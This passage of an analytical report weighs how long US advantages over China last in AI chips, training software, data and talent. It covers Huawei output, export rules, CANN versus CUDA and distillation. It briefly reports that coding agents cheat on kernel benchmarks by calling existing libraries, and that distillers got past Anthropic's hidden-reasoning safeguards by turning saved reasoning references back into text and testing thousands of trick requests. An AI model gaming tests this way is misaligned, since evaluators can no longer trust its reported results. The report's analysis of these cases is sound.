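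Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese memory makers can process two million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. Other estimates put China's DRAM capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month, which would lower the result to about 8 to 13 million. The calculation also uses guesses for the Ascend 980's specifications, which Huawei has not published.

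In this optimistic case, logic dies could limit Huawei's output before memory does. Its 2030 output would have the computing power of 24 to 36 million Ascend 950s. If SMIC's transistors became 20% denser and nothing else improved, making the dies would take 1 to 1.5 million wafers a year, roughly all the advanced capacity that *Innovation under Pressure* projects China will have at the end of 2026. SMIC will probably expand and raise its yields by 2030, but it would still have to use DUV machines, so the figure of 12 to 18 million is best read as an upper limit.

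### Legal purchases from Nvidia

China could add computing power much faster by buying from Nvidia. Since loosening its rules in January 2026, the United States has approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan and incur a 25% tariff there. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company may buy up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China.

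The H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, though it has more memory. Ten full allowances would total a million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's entire 2026 output.

Only a small part of this has reached the mainland. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries in July as negligible. By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Those 600,000 chips have about two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's 2026 production. Beijing may let in fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, and it wants companies to prioritize Chinese chips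 for inference (running finished models).

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping H200-generation chips to China and did not explain why. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there under licence in the quarter ending 25 October. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter excludes data centre sales to China, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

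The $2.4 billion in sales is hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Each chip would have cost $4,000, about a third of the price of a weaker Nvidia card that Chinese companies are now ordering. Either Nvidia has not yet counted most of those chips as sales, or the anonymous sources overestimated the stockpile.

The weaker card is the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation chip that Nvidia can sell to China without breaching export controls. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million at about $11,400 each, and total Chinese orders exceed six million, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia may be able to make only three million worldwide in 2027, and one source said the company had told partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they ordered.

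Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, mentions one large buyer's projection that 700,000 of Nvidia's 5500 cards will arrive by the end of 2027. Chinese companies want them mainly for inference. Epoch AI compares Huawei's 950PR to the RTX Pro 6000, which is in the same family as the 5500 and has about the same speed and memory bandwidth as the 950PR. If the 5500 performs nearly as well as the 6000, 700,000 of them would nearly match the combined performance of Huawei's entire 2026 output of the 950PR.

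### Smuggled chips and memory

Street prices suggest that smuggling meets only part of the demand. AsiaOne reports that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $850,000) for a server with eight H200s at the end of October, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States bars China from buying, cost more than 20 million yuan. These prices don't show how many chips smugglers bring in, since they also reflect the rapid growth in demand for AI.

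Epoch AI made a rough estimate of how much HBM is smuggled into China. It treated unusual increases in the monthly revenue of two Samsung memory distributors as sales to China, then converted them into gigabytes at an assumed $15 per gigabyte. The estimated amount would be enough for the 80,000 Ascend 950DTs in its 2026 count. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative because a distributor's revenue can jump for many other reasons, including higher memory prices.

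Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, it would make only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. That much smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, compared with the $100 million to $150 million that the 2026 estimate implies.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. ByteDance and Alibaba train language models on advanced American chips in data centres abroad, according to *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026). Many of these data centres are in Southeast Asia. Renting gives Chinese developers access to chips such as the B300 that they cannot legally buy. Until November 2026, American export controls mostly covered shipments of chips rather than remote use.

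On 19 November a new American rule closed much of this gap. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it receives the chips.

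The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or several linked to work as one. Chinese companies could still rent smaller amounts at many separate sites. That would be useful for inference but not for training a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands of chips working together.

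The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Washington thinks chips sent to these countries are more likely to be diverted to unauthorised buyers. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

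Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with more than the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. How much computing power China loses will depend on how many of those licences the US government grants and whether it changes the threshold after the public comment period ends on 19 January.

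## How long does an advantage in training software last?

Nvidia's software advantage no longer stops Chinese companies from training large models on Chinese chips, though it still saves Nvidia's customers time and gets more work out of each chip. Huawei released CANN, the software for its Ascend chips, in 2018. By December 2025 China Telecom had trained models of up to more than a trillion parameters entirely on Ascend chips, so it took about seven years for the software to become usable in production. The remaining gap will probably matter little to the leading Chinese labs by around 2030, because AI agents can now write and tune much of the code. The know-how for running tens of thousands of chips at once will probably take longer to replicate, since nobody can test it without a cluster of that size.

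### The layers

The lowest layer consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Compilers translate them into the chip's instructions. Frameworks such as PyTorch let developers build a model from these operations without writing kernels. Communication libraries combine results from different chips. A higher layer of code divides a training run among thousands of chips, saves its progress and restarts it when hardware fails.

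| Layer | Nvidia chips | Ascend chips | Public or private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels and compilers | CUDA and libraries such as cuBLAS | CANN | CUDA's core and cuBLAS are private; much of CANN is public |
| Frameworks | PyTorch, Megatron-LM | PyTorch with a plug-in, MindSpore, MindSpeed | Public |
| Communication | NCCL | HCCL, part of CANN | Largely public |
| Running large clusters | Each lab's own tools | Each lab's own tools | Mostly private |

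Much of Nvidia's training software is therefore open to anyone, including Huawei, whose MindSpeed builds on the core of Nvidia's Megatron. Huawei began open-sourcing its own CANN software in August 2025, according to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank. It hopes outside developers will help improve the software.

ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* attributes CUDA's value to its very large set of libraries as well as its performance. Most AI developers write in PyTorch and never write CUDA code directly. Huawei's torch_npu plug-in lets standard PyTorch code run on its Ascend chips, so a model made of common operations can move fairly easily. New designs are harder to move because they often need kernels that exist only for Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's V4, for example, uses a form of attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones) that the standard operations don't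 cover.

### Why correct code can be slow

A kernel's speed depends on details of the chip that don't affect the answer. On Huawei's Ascend 910B2, data moves into the chip's working memory at full speed only if each row is a multiple of 512 bytes long (Gao, Pan and colleagues, *CANN Bench*, 2026). In a 16-bit format, a row of 4,096 numbers meets this condition, but adding one more number breaks it. The kernel still gives the right result, but the longer row loads more slowly.

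The 910B2 also has six kinds of unit that can work at the same time, some for arithmetic and others for moving data. Gao and colleagues calculate the shortest possible running time from the busiest one:

shortest time = the lowest achievable value of max(work for each unit / peak speed of that unit)

Suppose a kernel needs 1 millisecond of matrix arithmetic and 3 milliseconds of data movement. It takes 3 milliseconds if the two overlap perfectly and 4 if they run one after the other. Data movement is the bottleneck in 63% of the benchmark's 1,060 test cases, and matrix arithmetic in only 11%. A programmer who copies the schedule of an Nvidia kernel can easily leave the Ascend chip's arithmetic units idle.

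Huawei is also making its chips more like Nvidia's. Earlier Ascend chips applied each instruction to a whole block of numbers, which is efficient but hard to program. CUDA lets programmers write code for a single thread, and the chip runs many such threads in parallel. The Ascend 950 supports this style in hardware, and Epoch AI notes that Huawei used scarce chip area to do so. Wccftech quotes a Reuters report that Chinese technology companies plan to use the 950PR more widely, partly because it is more compatible with CUDA.

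### Google, Amazon and AMD

Google quickly replaced CUDA for its own use. In May 2017 it announced its first in-house chip for training AI models, a TPU, and by October 2018 it had used TPUs to train BERT, then a leading language model. In 2022 Google reported that training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, used 46% of the peak speed of 6,144 TPUs. Nvidia and Microsoft had reached about 30% on Nvidia chips with a model of similar size.

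Amazon's Trainium chips became available to customers in 2022. By late 2025 Amazon had built a cluster of nearly 500,000 second-generation chips for Anthropic, which also uses TPUs. AMD released ROCm, its alternative to CUDA, in 2016, but didn't get a very large order until October 2025, when OpenAI ordered six gigawatts of chips.

Google and Amazon could concentrate on a few large users who were willing to adapt their models and code. AMD sells to everyone, so it has to support code that thousands of other developers wrote for Nvidia chips. China's position is closer to Google's, at least for frontier models, because it needs only a handful of labs to adapt their code, with help from Huawei's engineers. But Google designed its chips, compilers and models in-house, while Huawei has to work with labs that have spent years tuning their code for Nvidia.

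### From R2's failure to Xing 4

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese regulators encouraged it to switch to Huawei's Ascend chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor, R2, on them. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team never completed a successful run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training.

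The failure is better evidence of how hard it is to switch than of what Ascend chips can do. In December of the same year, *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described how China Telecom had trained models with 105 billion to more than a trillion parameters on Ascend from start to finish. China Telecom had worked with Huawei's chips and software over several generations of models. Its engineers compared individual operations and whole runs across different hardware to catch numerical errors, which can spoil a run without crashing it.

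Several other Chinese groups trained on domestic chips in 2026:

- **Meituan**, a food delivery company, finished training LongCat 2.0 in June on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. ByteDance has also pretrained its Seed-OSS model on Chinese chips. Both cases come from a Korean news report, 정 (2026), in *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속*, which relies on Chinese state media.
- **China Telecom** pretrained a 285-billion-parameter member of its Xing 4 series on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, as its Xingchen AGI Lab explains in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026).
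- **The makers of JuZhou 1.0**, an image generator, used 224 Hygon accelerators. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes substantial software work with the hardware supplier's engineers, who had to patch individual operations.

Other teams have used Ascend only for post-training, the much shorter stage that adjusts a model after pretraining. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports an 800-step run on DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 128 Ascend 910Cs and no numerical failures. A Huawei-led team post-trained DeepSeek's largest model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Tom's Hardware points out that this does not show the chips can pretrain such a model, since pretraining took more than 32 trillion tokens of text.

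China Telecom also changed the model to suit the chip. The 910C is strong at multiplying matrices but relatively weak at other arithmetic and at reading memory. The lab therefore reduced the number of layers from 60 to 45 and made each one wider, which raised training throughput by about 10%. A better way of dividing the model among 1,024 processors raised it by about another 14.5%. A lab that wants to try a new design on Ascend has to do some of this work again.

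Feng wrote in June 2026 that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference, or running finished models, but were still struggling with training (*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*). On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve models on Ascend (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). Inference can still be difficult for teams with less expertise. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of two services on Ascend, lists missing operations, numerical faults and fragile methods for splitting models across chips.

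### Measured utilisation

Engineers measure training efficiency by model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. A common approximation is:

MFU = 6 × active parameters × tokens per second / (number of chips × peak operations per second)

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. The factor of 6 comes from two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to learn from the error.

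*ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured utilisation for the same one-billion-parameter model on both companies' chips. Nvidia's Megatron-LM reached 48.5% on H100s, and Huawei's MindSpeed reached 40.2% on Ascend 910s. At those rates, Huawei's customers would need about 21% more peak computing power to do the same work. That difference is small compared with the hardware gap, since Nvidia's B300 has about seven times the peak speed of an Ascend 950. But the test used only two chips of each kind, and in a separate run with 32 Ascend chips, MindSpeed's utilisation was 33.6%.

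MFU also varies greatly between models and chips, and an Ascend chip with a higher MFU can still do less useful work per second. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining on B300s, or 18% including slow periods after restarts. At 21%, a B300 does about 470 trillion useful operations a second, while an Ascend 910C at 40% would do about 310 trillion.

Poorly tuned software can reduce performance far more than these figures suggest. Epoch AI cites a test in which two programs for serving models ran on the same Nvidia rack, and one produced almost five times as many tokens per chip as the other. A lab that moves to Ascend without expert help could easily lose more performance to poorly tuned software than to the difference between the chips.

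### What AI agents can already write

He and colleagues had AI agents write complete training frameworks from an empty repository. The agents first had to reproduce the results of an established framework bit for bit. They could then rearrange the calculations to make them faster, and a real training run tested each change for speed and training quality. The agents could not edit the tests.

All seven AI-written frameworks beat the established ones, by 4.7% to 33.2%. In one H100 run the agent overtook Megatron-LM after about ten hours. On the one-billion-parameter model, utilisation rose from 40.2% to 46.4% on Ascend but only from 48.5% to 50.8% on the H100, so Nvidia's relative lead in utilisation shrank from 21% to about 9%. The agents probably gained more on Ascend because Huawei's engineers had left more room for improvement.

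Restricting access to American models may not prevent this. In one Ascend run, He and colleagues used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and the framework it wrote also beat the reference, with 24.9% utilisation against 23.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote another Ascend framework, which they used for a longer training run. The resulting model averaged 38.2 across eight benchmarks, compared with 38.9 for a model trained with MindSpeed.

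Agents are less reliable when they have to write individual kernels for unfamiliar chips. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 110 PyTorch operations on six platforms: Nvidia, three named Chinese brands and two anonymous ones. Agents had 30 minutes for each operation. A kernel passed only if it gave correct results in every test case, covering different sizes, number formats and memory layouts.

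Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote correct kernels for 83% to 96% of the operations, depending on the platform. On five platforms, the kernels ran at 80% to 89% of the speed of the existing versions. On one of the anonymous platforms, they ran at only 18% of that speed, although 89% were correct. The agent used up to about twice as many tokens and twice as much time on the other platforms as on Nvidia's. Some other agents did far worse, and one fell from 87% correct on Nvidia to 25% on chips from Iluvatar CoreX. Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model, so agents can probably do better now.

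Kernel tests need strong protection against cheating, because an agent can call the existing library and present the result as its own work. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) also describes this problem. To detect it, Zang and colleagues ran each kernel a second time with its main function disabled and checked whether the answer stayed the same, which would mean the kernel had not computed it.

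Huawei now maintains a similar benchmark for its own Ascend chips, with 53 operations and 80 hidden test cases for each. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier system, EvoKernel, that raised the share of correct Ascend kernels from 11% to 83% by letting the model learn from previous attempts. The shortage of experienced Ascend kernel programmers therefore matters less than it did two years ago.

Hobbyists have used AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs. The job suits AI agents because software can compare each attempt with the original.

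The same method works for much of CUDA, since anyone with an Nvidia chip can run a closed library and record the correct outputs. But an exact copy of Nvidia's code would be of little use on an Ascend chip, so agents have to match what the code does and then find a fast way to do it on different hardware. Correctness and speed are both easy to measure for a kernel, and even a small training framework takes only days.

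Testing the software for a large cluster takes much more computing time. Some faults appear only after thousands of chips have run together for weeks, and each attempt to reproduce them takes chips away from training. The largest test by He and colleagues used 32 chips, while Meituan's cluster had 50,000. Labs also rarely publish the tools they use at that scale. An actor with few chips therefore gets less practice at making software work on large clusters, the skill it most needs to learn, even if it has excellent AI programmers.

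### Does scarcity help CANN?

Epoch AI argues that export controls could make Huawei's CANN improve faster. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading labs pushed it to its limits and reported what went wrong. Chinese labs that cannot get enough Nvidia chips have to do the same for Huawei's software. They also publish more of their designs than most American labs, which helps Huawei plan its next chips.

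Some Chinese companies are already sharing their software. DeepSeek's release of DeepInfer gives other companies code that has run in a large commercial service. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that a Huawei engineer told an event on 6 December how the company had contributed a plug-in system to vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. But Chinese developers also divide their efforts between many brands of chip. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's FlagOS, which aims to let one model run on all of them, now supports 35 chips from 21 manufacturers.

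Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can. Epoch AI thinks the cycle of use and improvement is at an early stage and CANN is years behind CUDA. CEIAS also finds that developers prefer Nvidia for training, partly because of its software. That preference is limited evidence about CANN, because Nvidia's chips are also much faster, and a lab short of computing power would want them even if the software were equally good. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, named limited computing power, not software, as the biggest constraint on the company's new M4 model.

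Still, the preference slows CANN down. If the best labs keep their most ambitious training runs on Nvidia chips, Huawei's engineers will see fewer of the problems that arise in frontier training. DeepSeek's next model may be the best test of CANN. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese report from November, based on industry sources, that DeepSeek will try Ascend again. If it pretrains V5 there on schedule, a leading lab will have gone from failing on Ascend to succeeding in about two years. If it switches back to Nvidia again, that would suggest that the successes at China Telecom and Meituan don't yet carry over to labs whose designs change quickly, and 2030 would look too early.

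## How long does an advantage in training data last?

Most advantages in training data last less than two years. Public web text is free, and a developer with access to a stronger model can collect a useful training set from its answers within days. Expert work and training tasks cost more and probably take about a year to match. Records of people using AI products and of robots at work may be the hardest to obtain, but there is little evidence so far that lacking them has held a rival back.

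### Web text and paid human work

Pretraining mostly uses text from the public web. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. The hard part is extracting the text and removing duplicates and junk, and groups outside the leading AI labs have learned to do this well. In 2024 the AI company Hugging Face published FineWeb, a cleaned set of 15 trillion tokens, about half of what DeepSeek used to pretrain its largest model. In 2025 Hugging Face added about 3 trillion tokens from PDF files.

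Substitutes for private training datasets have appeared quickly. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 without releasing its training data, and the volunteer group EleutherAI published an alternative, the Pile, seven months later. Substitutes that avoid unlicensed copyrighted text have taken longer. In June 2025, EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. A small model trained on it performed about as well as Meta's Llama models of the same size from 2023, a lag of about two years.

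Some publishers now charge for access. Google reportedly pays the forum site Reddit $60 million a year, and Amazon pays the New York Times at least $20 million. Rivals can often sign similar deals, as OpenAI has with Reddit. Using books without permission can cost more. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies.

Developers also pay people to write example answers and grade outputs. Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and other professionals for this work, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. At $85 an hour, 100,000 hours of expert work costs $8.5 million before Mercor's fee, far less than a large cluster. Suppliers serve competing labs, and when Meta bought 49% of the data company Scale AI in June 2025, Google and OpenAI reportedly took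 their work elsewhere. A rival can therefore buy similar work within months if it knows what to ask for, although that knowledge is harder to buy.

### Tasks and graders

After pretraining, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a coding task, the grader can be a set of software tests. For a legal memo, it may be another model that applies a lawyer's list of criteria. The model works in a setting called an environment, such as a copy of a website or a software project.

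A market for these tasks developed in 2025, when Anthropic's leaders reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. In interviews Epoch AI published in January 2026, people in the industry said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. At those prices, a set of 10,000 would cost $2 million to $20 million.

Training tasks lose value as models improve. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, its pass-or-fail scores have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. When every attempt passes, the scores no longer separate good attempts from bad ones, and training depends on that difference. A leading lab therefore has to keep buying harder tasks, while a follower with a weaker model can still train on last year's.

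Training tasks in coding and mathematics are easy to replace because software can check the answers. In 2025, the SWE-smith project produced 50,000 coding tasks from 128 public software projects. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that it had built more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for its V3.2 model, with much of the work automated. Developers can also use a rival's model for this work. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, and some labs generate tens of thousands of tasks this way.

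Private tasks made by experts are more likely to give a lasting advantage, especially in fields such as law and medicine, where no program can check the result. A poor grader can also teach a model to get high scores without doing the work, and finding such faults takes practice. But competitors can hire experts too, and the tasks go out of date, so an advantage of one to two years seems more likely than one of five.

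### Distillation step by step

Distillation begins with prompts in the areas that a developer wants to improve. The developer sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers, along with the written reasoning if it can get it. It throws out answers that fail a check, such as a software test. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers token by token. Training minimises

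loss = −average of log *p*(next token | prompt and earlier tokens)

where *p* is the probability that the student assigns to the token the teacher wrote. A lab that distils its own model can also match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, which contain more information. An outsider usually gets only the text.

DeepSeek prepared about 800,000 examples for its R1 model and also used them to train smaller models. If another developer bought the same number of answers from a commercial model, each 8,000 tokens long, at $10 per million tokens, the 6.4 billion tokens would cost $64,000. Prompts would cost extra, and if half the answers were rejected, the developer would have to buy twice as many. Training a 32-billion-parameter student model once on those tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations (6 × 32 billion × 6.4 billion), which 100 H100s at 40% utilisation would finish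 in about nine hours.

Distillation transfers reasoning well. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after DeepSeek trained it on the 800,000 examples. The same base model scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead. But the model being trained must be large enough to benefit fully. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same examples scored 28.9%.

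Broad knowledge transfers less well. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style but hardly improved on tasks that the examples did not cover. By contrast, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports research in which distilled models could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected answers contained little about either subject. The two findings are compatible if the distilled model already has the relevant facts from pretraining and learns from the answers how to use them.

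Anthropic also warns that the safeguards around Claude don't transfer to models trained on its outputs. Such a model may learn some of Claude's refusals, but it can't learn the filters that run outside Claude.

Distillation also requires someone else to build the teacher model first, though it can begin soon after that model is released. When Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by MiniMax, the Chinese developer allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

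### The allegations of 2026

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and forbids this use of its outputs. It has accused several Chinese developers of getting around the ban with fake accounts.

| Published in 2026 | Accused | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | 28 million |
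| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July |
| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million, May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |

The February campaigns used about 24,000 accounts. The June figure comes from *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026). At its peak, the Alibaba campaign allegedly collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day, enough to gather 800,000 answers in under seven hours. If all 151 million answers had been 8,000 tokens long, they would have totaled 1.2 trillion tokens and cost $12 million at the price assumed above. The real totals were probably much smaller, because a coding agent makes many short requests during one task.

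OpenAI has made similar accusations. According to Just Security, it told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that at the end of September OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no hard evidence that people linked to Moonshot were responsible.

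Chen and Zhang (2026) made the Chinese case in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the state-run Global Times. Alibaba had not commented when the article appeared. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate but objects to the fraud and the lack of permission. Fortune (2026) places the dispute in a wider argument about where fraud ends and standard practice begins.

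American agencies have sided with the labs. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six firms and called distillation the "core" of the firms' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But part of their evidence is wrong or badly worded. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although both came out later than that and R1 was released in January 2025.

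A delay at Z.ai is better evidence that distillation matters. The company planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It still released GLM-5.4 that month, which it built on an existing model. Distillation therefore seems to speed up Z.ai's work without being essential to it.

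The US government has done little beyond issuing advice. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts sales of American goods to listed organisations. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the administration had still not listed any developer of open-weight models over distillation.

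### Can a lab protect its outputs?

The reasoning behind an answer is the most valuable part for distillation, so labs try to hide it. Claude returns a coded reference, which Anthropic's servers can use to look up the full reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Another lab tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Anthropic has since restricted users' ability to change a conversation's history, according to Zhou.

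Distillers can also switch to another lab's models. Moonshot reportedly began to distil Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Others buy saved conversations from resellers that give users in China access to American models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade harder to stop than direct attacks. Strong defences at one lab may therefore extend its advantage by only a few months unless its competitors have them too.

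Keeping a model private protects its outputs better. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the public. But in September it warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking, Ruberry reports. If that is right, Z.ai matched an important ability without access to Mythos's outputs.

Anthropic argues that export controls also limit distillation, because large campaigns need advanced chips. The nine-hour example above suggests that restricting access to chips does little to limit simple distillation into a mid-sized model. Chips matter more when the student model has trillions of parameters, or when the developer follows distillation with a long period of reinforcement learning.

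### Records from a billion users

OpenAI and Google each have a chatbot with over a billion users. Their records show what people ask for, when they rephrase a question and which answers they accept. No rival can buy a full equivalent, and building a product with that many users takes years.

Such records help with narrow products. In 2025 Cursor, an American maker of coding software, trained its code-completion model on users' reactions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. But Cursor was only about three years old, so a newcomer with a popular product can collect enough data for its own purposes fairly quickly.

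The evidence that usage records determine which company has the best general model is weaker. Before autumn 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumers' chats by default, yet Claude was already among the best models for coding. User feedback can also make a model worse. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered people, and later said that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem.

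Chinese developers also have large user bases. China had 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, according to a government-run survey. Developers can also train their models on customers' requests paired with answers from American models. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, presented the replies as those of its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of them for training.

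Usage records may become more valuable as agents take on longer jobs, because the records then show whether weeks of work succeeded. But business customers have the most demanding work, and contracts and privacy rules often keep their records out of training.

### Factories and robots

Physical data is the one area where China may lead. It installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Rhodium Group says China's concentration of electronics manufacturers lets it revise robot designs and expand production quickly. The government also wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70% penetration of the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, though Rhodium Group calls these targets vague.

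The number of robots in use is a poor measure of how much useful data they produce. Most factory robots repeat programmed movements, so a year of records from one may teach a model almost nothing new. Developers get more useful data when people guide robots through varied tasks. The Chinese company AgiBot has published more than a million such demonstrations, recorded on about 100 robots, and foreign rivals can download them.

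American companies are collecting physical data quickly too. Generalist AI, a start-up, said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of data from robots and people handling objects and was adding 10,000 hours a week. A competitor that started from nothing at the same pace would need 27 weeks to match that, but by then Generalist would have twice as much. The competitor would also need the equipment and workers, which are probably cheaper and easier to find in China.

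Data from one robot is only partly useful for another with different hands or sensors, so the company that sells the most robots could build a lead that outsiders can't close by distilling models or downloading data. If China gains such a lead, it could plausibly last three to five years. That is a guess, because no company has yet deployed general-purpose robots on a large enough scale to test it. Foreign governments could shrink the lead by keeping Chinese connected devices out of their markets, since Chinese firms would collect less data from factories and homes abroad.

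## How long does an advantage in skilled people last?

An advantage in AI researchers probably lasts two or three years. Several new labs have caught up in about that time by hiring from the leaders or training their own people. Chipmaking experience takes longer to build, but SMIC got from 28 nm to 7 nm much faster after it hired a whole team from its rivals. An advantage in lithography engineers lasts longest, because ASML's suppliers hold much of the know-how behind an EUV machine. AI agents are now taking over some of AI researchers' work, which shifts some of the advantage from scarce talent to chips.

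### What one person can carry

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded using published articles alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one, and they gained tacit knowledge from them. How much of this knowledge a single hire brings depends on how the work is divided.

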